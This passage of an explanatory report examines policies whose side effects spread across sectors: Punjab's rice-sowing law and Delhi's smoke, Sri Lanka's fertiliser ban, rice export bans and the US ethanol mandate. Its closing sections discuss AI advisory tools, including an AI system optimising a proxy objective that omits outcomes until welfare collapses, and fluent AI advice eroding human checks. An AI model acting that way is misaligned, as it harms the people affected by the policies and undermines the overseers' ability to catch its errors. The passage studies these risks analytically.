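Rice planted later ripens later, and farmers then need the same field for wheat, which yields less if they sow it late. Combine harvesters leave straw that gets in the way of sowing, and fire is the quickest way to remove it. Burning is illegal, but Tiwari cites estimates that the average expected fine in Haryana is $0.75, while clearing a field without fire costs about $50. A later harvest leaves less time for the alternatives and moves the fires into November, when cooler air and weaker winds disperse smoke more slowly.

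Balwinder-Singh, McDonald and colleagues (2019) checked these steps with satellite data in *Tradeoffs between groundwater conservation and air pollution from agricultural fires*. They estimated planting and harvest dates from how green each patch of rice land looked through the season, counted fires, and compared 2003–2008 with 2009–2017. To measure air quality, they used estimates up to 2015 of PM2.5, particles under 2.5 micrometres across that reach deep into the lungs.

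| | Before the laws | After the laws |
|---|---|---|
| Punjab rice harvested by 26 October | about 40% | 14% |
| Date of peak burning | 24 October | around 4 November |
| Fires per day at the peak | 490 | 681 |

The average harvest across the two states came eight days later. Peak fire intensity was 39 per cent higher, and average November PM2.5 in New Delhi was 29 per cent higher.

A comparison of one region before and after a law cannot isolate the law's effect, because other things change too. Between the two periods, rice production rose by 11 per cent, which left more straw to burn, and Delhi gained other sources of pollution. Balwinder-Singh and colleagues point out that PM2.5 rose more in November than in any other month, which suggests that fires are a more likely cause than traffic or industry. Average winds were also stronger in the later period, which should have made the air cleaner.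 The researchers still describe their results as first inferences and call for regional modelling to confirm them.

### How much of the pollution comes from the law?

Part of the November increase in pollution came from fires that would otherwise have burned in October. Tiwari estimates that the laws raised the number of fires in November by 54 per cent and cut the number in October by 58 per cent. The 29 per cent increase in November pollution therefore overstates the change over the whole burning season.

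A delay alone would change only the timing of the smoke, so it matters whether farmers also burned more. In *Unintended Consequences of Indian Groundwater Preservation Law on Crop Residue Burning*, Agarwala, Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta (2021) compared 109 electoral districts on both sides of the borders separating Punjab and Haryana from three neighbouring states without such a law. Relative to the change on the other side, burning on the regulated side rose by 19 to 47 per cent in October and November after 2009, depending on the statistical model. The spring burning of wheat straw, which the law should hardly affect, showed no significant change.

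This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it covers only five states, and the two that adopted the law were burning far more straw than the others before it passed. When the researchers left out the districts on the border, the estimate stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant.

Each farmer may have fewer days to clear a field, but the region's burning season appears to have grown longer. *Detection of delay in post-monsoon agricultural burning* (2021) found that a shorter gap between harvest and sowing coincided with a 42 per cent increase in total burning. *Long term influence of groundwater preservation policy on stubble burning* (Kant, Chauhan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the autumn burning season grew from about 37 days to 48. Both findings can be true because different farmers may be burning at more widely spread times.

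Sembhi and colleagues (2020) present the strongest challenge in *Post-monsoon air quality degradation across Northern India*. They used an air-quality model to simulate the 2016 fires on the old schedule, and found that the shift of about ten days worsened Delhi's pollution by only 3 per cent that season. The amount of straw burned mattered far more than the date. In other years, the weather could change the size of the effect of timing and even its direction.

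Liu, Mickley and colleagues (2022) seem to disagree. *Cascading Delays in the Monsoon Rice Growing Season and Postmonsoon Agricultural Fires* estimates that without the delays, PM2.5 from smoke would have been 11 to 21 per cent lower on average in New Delhi and two cities nearer the fires between 2008 and 2019. Down To Earth's *Delayed paddy plantation has cascading effect on north India's air pollution* puts the reduction for New Delhi at 12 per cent.

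Much of the gap may arise because the two groups measured different things. Smoke from crop fires makes up 25 to 70 per cent of New Delhi's PM2.5 in late October and early November, according to research that Balwinder-Singh and colleagues cite. A 12 per cent cut in smoke would reduce total PM2.5 by about 3 to 8 per cent, and the lower figure matches the estimate for 2016. Both estimates leave out any extra straw that farmers burned because they were short of time. If Agarwala and colleagues are right that burning increased, the law did more damage than the change of date alone would have done.

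Delhi would still have a serious pollution problem without the law. *Decadal Analysis of Delhi's Air Pollution Crisis* (2025) reports that straw fires in Punjab fell from 71,304 in 2021 to 9,655 in 2024 without any apparent effect on the city's air quality index. But Kant and colleagues found that fires and PM2.5 both declined in 2016–2019 compared with 2011–2015. Weather and other emissions change from year to year, so neither comparison establishes how much the fires contribute to Delhi's pollution.

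### Did the law save groundwater?

Singh expected the later date to slow the annual fall in the water table by about 30 centimetres, or 65 per cent. He calculated that farmers would apply about 28 centimetres less water, but that net withdrawal would fall by only about 5 centimetres, because rain supplied part of that water and much of it would have seeped back into the ground. Groundwater fills only the gaps between soil particles, roughly 16 per cent of the volume, so withdrawing 5 centimetres less water keeps the water table about 30 centimetres higher.

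Kishore and colleagues object that this forecast assumed full compliance and no other change in farmers' behaviour. But farmers planted more rice, drilled more wells and replaced old pumps with powerful submersible ones, and electricity stayed free. Kishore and colleagues compared Punjab and Haryana with a weighted combination of states that had no such law, and found that over-extraction continued and the water table in the two states fell by more than half a metre a year.

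Satellite measurements suggest that any slowdown in groundwater loss was brief. Kant and colleagues estimate that Punjab lost 1.29 cubic kilometres of groundwater a year in 2002–2009, 1.28 in 2010–2013 and 1.32 in 2014–2017. Haryana's annual loss fell from 1.46 to 0.79, then returned to 1.46. Rainfall was better after 2010, so drought does not explain the later losses.

The water table might have fallen faster without the law, so its decline doesn't prove that the law failed. Studies that try to estimate this disagree. Sharma, Sidana and colleagues (2021), in *Role of public policy in sustaining groundwater*, found that levels kept dropping after the law, especially in districts that grow a lot of rice. *An Appraisal of Legal Framework for Groundwater Governance in Punjab* credits the law and other incentives with easing stress on aquifers. But the law clearly didn't solve the problem. By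 2022 the authorities classed 114 of Punjab's 150 groundwater blocks as over-exploited, according to *Machine Learning for Sustainable Rice Production* (2025).

### Did anyone foresee Punjab's smoke?

Singh worked at the Punjab State Farmers Commission, which drafted the law. In his 2009 paper, he predicted that later harvests would cause "less pollution due to the increase in dew-factor". He also expected the law to encourage the use of machines such as the Happy Seeder, which sows wheat through rice straw without burning it. So at least one supporter of the law had considered its effect on smoke but predicted the opposite of what happened. Merton distinguished ignorance from error as reasons people fail to anticipate consequences, and this was an error.

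The smoke is now an expected effect of the law. ThePrint reported that India's Supreme Court has advised Punjab to reconsider the law because of the burning. If the state keeps the law unchanged, it will knowingly accept the extra smoke, even though it does not intend it. There may be good reasons to accept it, and Agarwala and colleagues do not recommend repeal.

Many of the people who breathe the smoke live downwind, outside the two states. Tiwari puts the cost of the extra November pollution at 0.125 per cent of India's GDP a year, excluding early deaths and lost schooling. This working-paper figure is rough because it multiplies three estimates, and the estimate of PM2.5's effect on GDP has a wide margin of error. *Air quality impacts of crop residue burning in India and mitigation alternatives* gives a much larger cost of $23 billion a year, but that covers all crop burning in India,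 much of which would have happened without the law.

Local officials have little reason to protect people downwind. A study described by PreventionWeb found that crop fires decreased only when the wind carried smoke into the responsible bureaucrat's home district. The study also links exposure in the womb to crop smoke with deaths of infants and young children.

A wider analysis in 2008 could have identified the change in timing. Planners knew how long rice takes to ripen, when wheat must be sown and how farmers cleared straw, and weather records would have shown that November air is cooler and calmer. They could not have predicted the size of the effect with much confidence, since researchers with a decade of satellite data still disagree about it. But even a rough warning would have given them reason to look for a better version of the law. Liu and colleagues suggest allowing earlier planting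 in districts with less groundwater depletion, and Balwinder-Singh and colleagues suggest rice varieties that ripen faster.

### Sri Lanka bans synthetic fertiliser

President Gotabaya Rajapaksa's 2019 election manifesto promised to move Sri Lanka to organic farming over ten years. On 6 May 2021 his government banned imports of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides with almost no transition period. The country imported nearly all its synthetic fertiliser, so farmers could use only what remained in stock. The government relaxed the ban for tea and some other uses in October, then lifted it for all crops on 24 November.

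The government gave three reasons for the ban, none of which was maintaining the harvest. It wanted to protect health, especially from a chronic kidney disease common among farmers in the dry zone, although scientists have not established that fertiliser causes it. It also wanted to reduce soil and water pollution and to save foreign currency, which was running short.

Organic fertiliser could not fill the gap quickly. Urea, the main synthetic source of nitrogen, is 46 per cent nitrogen by weight, while compost typically contains 1 or 2 per cent. A field that needs 100 kilograms of nitrogen can get it from about 220 kilograms of urea or from 5 to 10 tonnes of compost, and crops can use only part of the nitrogen in compost in the first season. Sri Lanka had neither enough compost nor the means to distribute it in time.

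Rice farmers grow a main crop, called Maha, which they sow around October and harvest early the next year, and a smaller crop, called Yala, which they harvest around September. Sri Lanka's Department of Census and Statistics recorded these harvests of paddy (unmilled rice):

| Season | Paddy, million tonnes | Supply of fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Maha 2020/21 | 3.06 | Normal imports |
| Yala 2021 | 2.09 | Import ban, but stocks remained |
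| Maha 2021/22 | 1.93 | Ban in force at sowing |
| Yala 2022 | 1.46 | No ban, but scarce and expensive |

The main harvest fell by 37 per cent from one year to the next. The 2021 Yala crop was slightly larger than the one before, so the widely repeated claim that rice output dropped by a fifth within six months of the ban does not fit these figures.

Tea bushes live for decades and respond to lost nutrients with a delay. Sri Lanka's tea output rose to about 300 million kilograms in 2021, then fell by about 16 per cent in 2022. Export earnings fell less, from roughly $1.32 billion to $1.26 billion, because prices rose.

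### Separating the ban from the economic crisis

Sri Lanka was heading for a debt crisis before the fertiliser ban. The government had cut taxes sharply in late 2019, the pandemic stopped tourism, and foreign lenders had largely stopped lending to the country by the end of 2020. In the spring of 2022 the rupee lost more than 40 per cent of its value against the dollar, and the government stopped paying most of its foreign debt. The shortage of dollars was one reason for the ban, so it makes little sense to blame the ban for the whole crisis.

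Comparing the two rice seasons helps separate the ban's effects from those of other causes. In Maha 2021/22 the ban was in force when farmers sowed, and by the time it ended many had missed the best time to fertilise. The ban probably explains most of that season's loss, but perhaps not all, because world fertiliser prices had risen steeply and would have reduced imports anyway. The Yala 2022 harvest was 30 per cent smaller than the previous Yala harvest even though the ban had ended. By then the country lacked dollars for fertiliser and diesel, and war in Ukraine had raised the price of both. The 2022 tea figures also reflect a mix of these causes.

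The rise in food prices is harder to attribute to the ban. In December 2021, food prices in Colombo were 22 per cent higher than a year earlier. The Maha crop had not yet come in, although traders could already see that it would be small. By September 2022, annual food inflation had reached about 95 per cent. Much of that later increase came from the fall of the rupee, which made imported food and fuel more expensive.

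### The warnings in Sri Lanka

Many people foresaw this harm. The Sri Lanka Agricultural Economics Association warned the president in 2021 that, without synthetic fertiliser, average yields could fall by 25 per cent for rice, 35 per cent for tea and 30 per cent for coconut. Herman Gunaratne, a tea grower the president had chosen to help guide the change, said the country could lose half its tea crop. Most farmers surveyed that July by Verité Research, a Colombo think tank, also expected smaller harvests.

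So the losses were unintended, but the people who gave the warnings had anticipated them. It is less clear whether the president believed the warnings. Merton also described cases in which people want an immediate result so much that they don't consider what else will follow. This may describe a government desperate for dollars.

Rice farmers were the first to lose income. In January 2022 the government promised more than a million of them 40 billion rupees, about $200 million at the time. Higher prices could make up part of the loss for farmers who still had rice to sell. A farmer whose crop shrinks by a third earns as much as before if the price rises by half, but buyers then pay for the lost harvest through higher prices. Those prices hurt poor households most because they spend a large share of their income on food.

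Even an official who cared only about foreign currency could have seen the problem from the economists' warning. Sri Lanka spent about $260 million on imported fertiliser in 2020 and harvested about 5.1 million tonnes of paddy. Losing a quarter of that paddy would mean replacing about 850,000 tonnes of milled rice, which would cost about $340 million at $400 a tonne. Losing 35 per cent of tea exports would cost about another $430 million. Even if rising world prices had pushed the fertiliser bill to $400 million, the expected losses would have been nearly twice the saving.

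## How do food and fuel policies pass costs through trade?

Sri Lanka needed imported rice after its harvest shrank, and the price it paid depended partly on how other governments protected their own consumers. Governments often do this by restricting food exports with a ban, a quota or a tax. Fuel policy can also reduce food exports, because a country that turns grain into fuel has less to sell abroad.

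Export bans spread from one country to another. Suppose a drought raises the world price of rice. One exporting country bans exports, which keeps more rice at home and lowers the price there. Importers turn to the remaining exporters and bid up the world price. Traders in those exporting countries send more rice abroad, which raises prices at home and gives their governments a stronger reason to restrict exports too. Importing governments may then cut tariffs or subsidise imports to protect their consumers. These measures keep people buying rice while less is for sale, which pushes the world price up again.

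### Ten governments and a poor harvest

An example with invented numbers shows why each government acts and why it doesn't help them all. Ten countries of equal size trade rice freely. Five export it and five import it. After a poor harvest, rice costs $500 a tonne everywhere. Any government can hold its home price $100 below the world price, with an export tax of $100 a tonne if it exports rice or an import subsidy of $100 if it imports. (A ban is a stricter version of the tax.)

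The rice harvest is fixed, and consumers in all ten countries respond to prices in the same way. The average price they pay therefore has to stay at $500 for demand to match the harvest.

| Governments that act | World price | Home price where the government acts | Home price elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | – | $500 |
| One exporter | $510 | $410 | $510 |
| All five exporters | $550 | $450 | $550 |
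| All ten | $600 | $500 | – |

A government that acts makes rice $90 a tonne cheaper at home than if it had stayed out, whatever the others do. But when all ten act, their consumers pay $500 a tonne, the same as at the start. Importing countries now pay $600, and the extra $100 a tonne goes to the exporters' treasuries, which comes to $1 billion if 10 million tonnes are traded. An adviser, human or AI, who looked only at home prices would recommend the measure to all ten governments.

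The exporters succeed as long as the importers don't respond. With five export taxes and no subsidies, consumers in the exporting countries pay $450 and consumers in the importing countries pay $550. The exporters' farmers also lose, because they sell at $450.

Martin and Anderson (2011), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, make this argument with supply and demand curves. They compare governments shielding their consumers from rising world prices to a crowd standing up in a stadium, where nobody sees better but anyone who stays seated sees worse. They also calculate how much this shielding magnifies the price rise after a crop failure. If only half of any rise in the world price reaches consumers, the world price has to rise twice as far before people eat little enough to match the smaller harvest. The variance of the world price, a standard measure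 of volatility, is then four times as large. If only 15 per cent of the rise reaches consumers, the price rise is about 6.7 times as large and the variance 44 times.

### How much did trade policy add to the rice price in 2008?

According to Headey (2010), *Rethinking the global food crisis*, nominal maize and wheat prices roughly doubled between 2003 and mid-2008, and the price of rice tripled within months. Headey accepts that basic changes in supply and demand had permanently raised food prices, but argues that prices in June 2008 were well above that new level. In the journal version, Headey (2011) lists the usual explanations for the overshoot, such as speculation, a weak dollar, low interest rates and small grain stocks, and then notes that rice prices surged after India and Vietnam restricted exports.

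Martin and Anderson tried to measure the contribution of trade policy using the ratio of the domestic price to the world price in each country. The ratio falls when a government shields its consumers from a rising world price. They weighted the ratios by rice consumption and found that the average fell 46 per cent, from 1.33 in 2005 to 0.72 in 2008. They assumed that farmers could not grow more in the short run, that stocks were too low to help, and that consumers everywhere respond equally to prices. Under those assumptions, that drop adds about 46 per cent to the world price.

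The world price rose by 127 per cent, to 2.27 times its earlier level. Dividing 2.27 by 1.46, the factor for trade policy, gives 1.555, so everything other than trade policy would have raised the price by about 55.5 per cent. Trade policy's share is 46 out of 101.5 (46 plus 55.5), or 45 per cent. The same calculation for wheat gives 29 per cent.

These shares are rough. The method treats a 46 per cent drop in the ratio as a 46 per cent push on the world price, which works well only for small changes. If every country cut its ratio by 46 per cent, the world price would have to rise by 85 per cent to keep home prices unchanged, which would make trade policy's share larger. On the other hand, the method attributes the whole change in the ratio to policy, though some domestic prices may have been slow to follow the world market. Martin and Anderson also warn that their recent figures for developing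 countries are less reliable than the older ones.

Anderson, Ivanic and Martin, in *Food Price Spikes, Price Insulation, and Poverty*, found that shielding domestic markets from world prices in 2008 kept domestic food prices lower than they would otherwise have been in some developing countries, but made them higher in many others. Giordani, Rocha and Ruta describe a "multiplier effect" in export restrictions and found that restrictions raised world food prices significantly during the 2008–10 crisis.

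Forecasters can easily miss export restrictions. International agencies had predicted that slow pressures such as oil prices, biofuels and economic growth would keep food prices 40 to 50 per cent above their 2000 level for a decade. FoodNavigator's *Trade factors are major trigger of food prices hikes, says IFPRI* (2010) reports Headey's criticism that the simulations ignored how these mounting pressures can set off export restrictions. A forecast might therefore get the trend right but miss a year in which the price of rice triples.

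### India's rice restrictions, 2022–2025

India supplies about 40 per cent of the world's rice exports, so its export decisions affect importers more than any other country's do. In September 2022 it banned exports of broken rice, the cheapest grade, and put a 20 per cent tax on exports of some other types. On 20 July 2023 it banned exports of white rice other than basmati. The government noted that retail rice prices in India had risen 11.5 per cent over the past year. A general election was also due the following spring. In August India also taxed exports of parboiled rice.

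That month the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's rice price index rose by 9.8 per cent to a 15-year high. The United Arab Emirates and Russia had already suspended their rice exports within ten days of India's ban.

The Philippines buys most of its imported rice from Vietnam, but India's export ban still raised its prices because buyers who had lost their Indian supply turned to Vietnamese rice. Traders' fears that the El Niño weather pattern would damage Asian harvests also pushed prices up. By March 2024, rice in the Philippines cost 24.4 per cent more than a year earlier, the fastest rise since 2009. India did allow some exports to governments that asked for them, including those of the Philippines, Malaysia and Cameroon, so access to the world's largest supplier came to depend on diplomacy.

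It is unclear how much Indian consumers gained from the ban. Rice prices in India were still rising by more than 10 per cent a year in early 2024, although they might have risen faster without it. Indian farmers and traders missed out on higher prices abroad.

With its granaries full, India lifted the white rice ban in September 2024, at first with a minimum export price of $490 a tonne, which it dropped the next month. It ended the ban on broken rice in March 2025. Good harvests added to the supply, and by August 2025 Thai rice sold for less than $400 a tonne. The earlier shortage had raised costs for consumers in importing countries, but the falling prices now hurt farmers in one of them, the Philippines, which suspended rice imports from 1 September 2025 to protect them.

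### What did the American ethanol mandate change?

The Renewable Fuel Standard, which the United States Congress passed in 2005 and greatly expanded in 2007, requires suppliers of petrol and diesel to blend in set volumes of biofuel, most of which has been ethanol made from maize (corn). To help limit climate change, the law requires this ethanol to cause at least 20 per cent less greenhouse gas emissions than petrol over its whole life cycle, from growing the maize to burning the fuel.

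The programme has other aims too. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which runs it, expects its rule for 2026 and 2027 to bring over $10 billion to rural economies and more than 100,000 jobs, and to reduce oil imports by about 300,000 barrels a day, according to Rigzone's *EPA Adopts New RFS, Leaves Out Renewable Power*. Farm Policy News' *EPA Sets Record High Biofuel Blending Volumes* (2026) reports that the rule keeps 15 billion gallons a year for corn ethanol.

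*Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* (Lark, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) is the most disputed study of the mandate's side effects. It compares what happened between 2008 and 2016 with a scenario in which the 2005 law had stayed unchanged, a difference of 5.5 billion gallons of ethanol a year. It estimates how this extra demand changed crop prices, how farmers responded to those prices, and how the resulting changes in planting affected soil, water and air.

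| Outcome | Estimated effect of the 2007 expansion | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Maize price | +31% | 5% to 70% |
| Wheat price | +20% | 2% to 60% |
| Soybean price | +19% | −8% to 72% |
| Land planted with maize | +2.8 million hectares (8.7%) | 2.4 to 3.1 million |
| All cropland | +2.1 million hectares (2.4%) | 1.8 to 2.5 million |
| Nitrogen from synthetic fertiliser | +7.5% | 6.6% to 8.4% |
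| Nitrate leaching from farmland | +5.3% | 4.4% to 6.2% |
| Phosphorus run-off | +3.2% | 2.4% to 4.0% |

The narrow ranges in the lower rows are misleading because they leave out the uncertainty about prices. To estimate planting, the researchers fixed the price rises at 30 per cent for maize and 20 per cent for the other crops. If maize prices had risen by only 5 per cent, the effects on land and water would probably be well below all of those ranges.

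Nearly two-thirds of the extra nitrate came from existing cropland, where farmers planted maize more often. Maize needs more nitrogen than soybeans or wheat. Ploughing up new land did more to increase erosion and phosphorus run-off, partly because much of that land was steep.

New cropland also releases carbon from soil and plants. Lark and colleagues estimated the total at 398 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which includes carbon that grassland would have absorbed if farmers had retired more fields. Spread over 30 years and divided by the extra ethanol, that is 29.7 grams per megajoule. Nitrous oxide from the additional fertiliser raises the figure to 38.7 grams.

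In 2010 the EPA projected that land-use change inside the United States would reduce ethanol's emissions by 3.8 grams. Replacing that saving with the 38.7-gram increase estimated by Lark and colleagues raises the agency's total for ethanol from 73.2 grams to 115.7, which is 24 per cent more than petrol's 93.1. But that comparison keeps the rest of the EPA's old projection. When Lark and colleagues put their figure into a newer model from Argonne National Laboratory, ethanol's emissions were 3 per cent lower than petrol's, but only the 24 per cent figure appears in the abstract.

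### Was the new cropland really grassland?

Within weeks, Taheripour, Mueller and colleagues argued in *Comments on "Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard"* (2022) that the study greatly overstated ethanol's emissions. Some of these critics work at Argonne, which maintains the rival model, and Lark's team had funding from the National Wildlife Federation, among others. Lark and colleagues rejected every major objection in *Reply to Taheripour et al* (2022), though some of their answers are stronger than others.

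**Yields.** Taheripour and colleagues calculated that the extra ethanol needed 10.9 million acres of maize. Ethanol plants also produce animal feed, which saved 5.5 million acres, and better yields since 2008 saved another 9.6 million. By this calculation, maize needed 4.3 million fewer acres than in 2008. The reply is convincing here because most of the gain in yields would probably have happened without the mandate, and would then have freed land for other uses. Without the yield gains, the critics' figures give a net increase of 5.3 million acres, or 2.2 million hectares, close to the 2.1 million in the original study.

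**Fertiliser.** The critics said that standard estimates of ethanol's emissions already include nitrous oxide from maize fields, so adding 9 grams counted it twice. Lark and colleagues answered that the EPA's farming figures were based on regional averages, which leave out changes in crop rotation and the use of poorer land. That answers the objection to the comparison based on the EPA's projection, but double counting remains possible with Argonne's model, which uses records of farmers' actual fertiliser use.

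Besides the mandate, oil prices, tax credits and a ban on MTBE, a petrol additive that ethanol replaced, also increased ethanol use. Lark and colleagues allowed for the ban by using the 2005 law as their baseline. They add that their results per gallon would hold whatever caused the demand, so these other causes affect only how much of the damage to attribute to the law. *EPA publishes third RFS impact report* (Voegele, 2025) quotes the EPA as finding that the programme had "a modest positive effect" on biofuel production and consumption, and thus a modest negative effect on the environment.

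**The history of the land** matters most for emissions, because soil under old grass holds a lot of carbon that ploughing can release, while a field that has rested for a few years holds much less. Taheripour and colleagues looked at aerial images from two counties in Nebraska and Iowa and found that many "new" fields had been idle for less than ten years. Lark and colleagues replied that they took the amount of converted land from a federal land survey, which records whether land was pasture or conservation land, and not from the satellite map the critics checked. But they used the map to infer what the converted land was like, so the objection still bears on their carbon estimate.

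Most of the converted land came from the Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to keep fields under grass or other permanent cover for 10 to 15 years. The critics say that land left the programme because Congress cut its funding. The US Department of Agriculture's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) agrees that enrolment is independent of the mandate. Its figures show a net 2.0 million acres moving from crops into the programme in 2002–2007, then 4.7 million moving back to crops in 2007–2012. High grain prices and the funding cuts came at about the same time. The key question is whether farmers whose contracts had ended would have left more land in grass if maize had been cheaper. Lark and colleagues estimated this from farmers' past behaviour, but the critics doubt that the estimate is reliable.

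The department's economists also tested the carbon figure. Lark's numbers imply a loss of about 73 tonnes of carbon dioxide per acre. A field enrolled in the programme for 15 years would have had to absorb nearly 5 tonnes per acre every year to lose that much, whereas the department's model uses about 0.4. The gap is large, though the review acknowledges that some land had been enrolled for longer and that other researchers think this kind of model underestimates the carbon gained. Lark and colleagues cite field studies in which ploughing conservation land released about as much carbon as ploughing natural grassland. Both sides say that direct measurements are scarce.

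To show how much this changes the result, the table varies only the emissions from American land and keeps the rest of the EPA's 2010 projection. Critics argued that the study overstated soil carbon losses by a factor of two to eight, and the last two rows use the ends of that range. For simplicity, these rows apply the correction to the whole carbon figure, not just to soil carbon.

| Assumption about American land | Ethanol, grams per megajoule | Compared with petrol |
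|---|---|---|
| EPA's 2010 projection | 73.2 | −21% |
| Lark and colleagues | 115.7 | +24% |
| Without the disputed nitrous oxide | 106.7 | +15% |
| Also with half the carbon loss | 91.9 | −1% |
| Also with an eighth of the carbon loss | 80.7 | −13% |

Soil carbon alone can determine whether ethanol looks better or worse than petrol. But on the EPA's other figures, ethanol misses the 20 per cent target even in the row most favourable to the critics. To argue that ethanol meets the target, the critics need a different estimate for the rest of the life cycle, such as the one from Argonne's model. The dispute was still running in December 2022, when the journal published Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), *Reply to Falconi et al*.

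The estimates for nitrate depend on how much the mandate raised prices and how often farmers then planted maize, so the arguments about soil carbon don't affect them.

### Costs in other countries

Lark and colleagues modelled only the United States, but when maize becomes more expensive, farmers elsewhere may clear land to grow more of it, a form of leakage. In 2010, the EPA projected emissions from this foreign land clearing at 30.1 grams per megajoule, about two-fifths of ethanol's total, while Argonne estimates 5.4 grams using its own model.

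Economists have to use models to estimate how much land is cleared because the United States burns more grain as ethanol, since observing fields can't isolate that effect. A farmer in Brazil who clears a hectare responds to the price of maize, which depends on American ethanol, Chinese demand, the weather and much else. New farmland and higher yields will make up some of the grain shortfall, and people and animals will eat less. A model in which yields respond strongly to prices will produce a low estimate of land clearing.

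Ethanol's carbon score can improve when people eat less. Taheripour and colleagues criticize the original study for giving no credit for the emissions avoided when higher grain prices reduce food consumption. Such a credit is consistent as carbon accounting, because food that nobody grows causes no emissions. But when a poor family abroad can afford less food, the calculation then counts that as a benefit of the fuel.

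Such a family has little influence on the decision. Indian ministers answer to Indian voters, and the EPA promotes its rule by listing gains for American farmers. People in Delhi who breathe smoke from Punjab can turn to India's Supreme Court, but a rice buyer in Manila has no comparable court. Martin and Anderson found that the World Trade Organization, which limits tariffs, had no effective rules against export restrictions.

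## Why might AI tools overlook effects in linked policy areas?

Governments in India, Sri Lanka and the United States caused harm in linked policy areas without using AI tools, so anyone who expects the tools to make such harm more common has to explain why. Pilditch attempts a conceptual explanation in his January 2024 report. He maps the causes and describes how they affect one another, but he doesn't simulate the map or measure how strong the effects are.

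### Seven factors that reinforce one another

In Pilditch's account, people such as ministry staff use AI tools such as language models for forecasts and plans, some of the advice is wrong, and the errors have costs. Seven factors increase the use, the errors or the costs.

1. *Problem opacity.* The ministry's questions involve deep uncertainty, and it rarely gets clear feedback on past answers. Analysts therefore want help, but they also find it hard to spot the tool's mistakes.
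2. *Misplaced trust.* Nobody catches the mistakes, so analysts come to treat the lack of corrections as a good record.
3. *Declining human skill.* Careful forecasting by people starts to look like a needless expense. The ministry cuts it and loses the staff who could have checked the tool.
4. *More convincing output.* Newer versions of the tool produce more plausible plans, whether or not the forecasts behind them are more accurate.
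5. *Wider uptake.* Other departments and governments adopt the tool because it saves money and because they fear being left behind.
6. *Similar decisions.* Organisations that share an adviser tend to make the same choices, including the same mistakes.
7. *Problem interdependence.* A bad decision in one policy area does damage in others.

Some of these factors strengthen earlier ones. People take wider uptake as evidence that the tool works, so they trust it even more. As human skill declines, plausible errors become harder to detect.

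In this argument, interdependence makes each error more harmful because the damage spreads to linked areas. The damage also changes those areas, which makes the next forecast harder and adds to problem opacity. In Pilditch's example, a country isolates itself for fear of a pandemic and runs short of traded food. Analysts would then have to forecast food prices in a market without its usual suppliers, and their old records might be little help.

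Pilditch concludes that the harm will grow faster than the use of the tools. The expected cost is the number of decisions, times the share that are wrong, times the average cost of a wrong one. If 5 per cent of 100 decisions are wrong, at an average cost of $1 million each, the expected cost is $5 million. Doubling only the number of decisions doubles the cost to $10 million, but doubling all three figures raises it eightfold to $40 million.

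The multiplication is sound, but Pilditch has no data showing that all three figures will rise together. His argument also depends on mistakes staying hidden, because a visible failure would reduce trust in the tool. Some mistakes are hard to see. Phosphorus, for example, can build up in a lake for years before anyone notices. But governments sometimes correct bad decisions quickly, as Sri Lanka's did when it abandoned its fertiliser ban in less than seven months.

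Pilditch also doubted the tools were any good at this kind of reasoning. He cited a 2023 test in which GPT-4 forecast less accurately than people did. Developers have since replaced that model several times, so the result is weak evidence about current tools. Pilditch expected accuracy to improve gradually, perhaps beyond human levels, but thought cheaper and more persuasive tools might cancel the benefit by encouraging people to use them for problems the tools can't handle.

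### When many governments share one adviser

Suppose ten governments each have a 10 per cent chance of overlooking a side effect. If they work independently, on average one of them will overlook it, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If all ten follow the same answer from one AI tool, the average is still one, but there is a 10 per cent chance that they all overlook it. In that case, no country makes a different choice that could show the others what they missed.

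A mistake can also do more harm when everyone makes it at once than when people make it separately. In one of Pilditch's examples, AI tools advise two neighbouring countries to acquire the same piece of land. Both value it highly and neither backs down, so they end up in conflict. A shared AI adviser could prevent this if it were accurate and accounted for what its other users were about to do. Users can also get more varied answers by tailoring their prompts, though Pilditch thinks some similarity would remain because the tools have common designs or training data.

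*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes failures of a single dominant model from correlated failures across several models. Buying from a different company protects a government from a fault in one product, but less so from an omission that several products share because they were trained on much the same text.

Human advice can converge too. Many governments consult the same international lenders and consultancies, and rice exporters copied one another's restrictions in 2008 without sharing any tool. AI would make the problem worse only if it reduced the variety of advice governments now get.

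### Two kinds of tool and four causes

A tool's assumed scope can be narrower than its user realises in at least four ways, and these depend on the kind of tool. A *specialised optimiser* searches for the settings that give the best value of a stated quantity, such as the fertiliser schedule with the highest yield. A general *language model* generates text in reply to questions on almost any subject.

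| Cause | Specialised optimiser | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| The objective omits outcomes | Yes | Mainly when it works towards a set target |
| The data predate the change | Yes | Yes |
| The question fixes the frame | Rarely, because the designer has already fixed it | Yes |
| The user takes a fluent answer for a complete one | Rarely, though a precise figure can have the same effect | Yes |

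### An objective that omits outcomes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI system whose objective counts only some of the attributes of the world that contribute to human welfare. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources prevent people from having unlimited amounts of everything. The system keeps changing the world to increase its objective.

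For example, suppose a country divides 30 units of resources between food (f), water (w) and livelihoods (l), and its welfare is

ln f + ln w + ln l

The logarithm (ln) means each extra unit adds less than the one before. The agriculture ministry's optimiser counts only food and takes what it needs equally from water and livelihoods.

| Food | Water | Livelihoods | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 6.66 |
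| 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.91 |
| 16 | 7 | 7 | 6.66 |
| 20 | 5 | 5 | 6.21 |
| 29.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.21 |

Each row is better than the one above by the ministry's measure, but welfare rises only until food reaches 10 units, and by 16 units the whole gain is gone. A pilot that stopped at 10 units would raise welfare, but it would be poor evidence for expanding the programme.

Welfare rises at first because food is scarce. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the welfare added by a little more of it, divided by the resources used to provide it. In this example, that is 1 divided by the amount the country has. Food's sensitivity starts at 1/5, or 0.2, and the other two attributes start at 1/12.5, or 0.08, so moving resources into food raises welfare. At 10 units each, all three sensitivities are 0.1, and moving more resources into food lowers welfare. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell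 prove that small early steps raise welfare if the objective covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the system wastes nothing.

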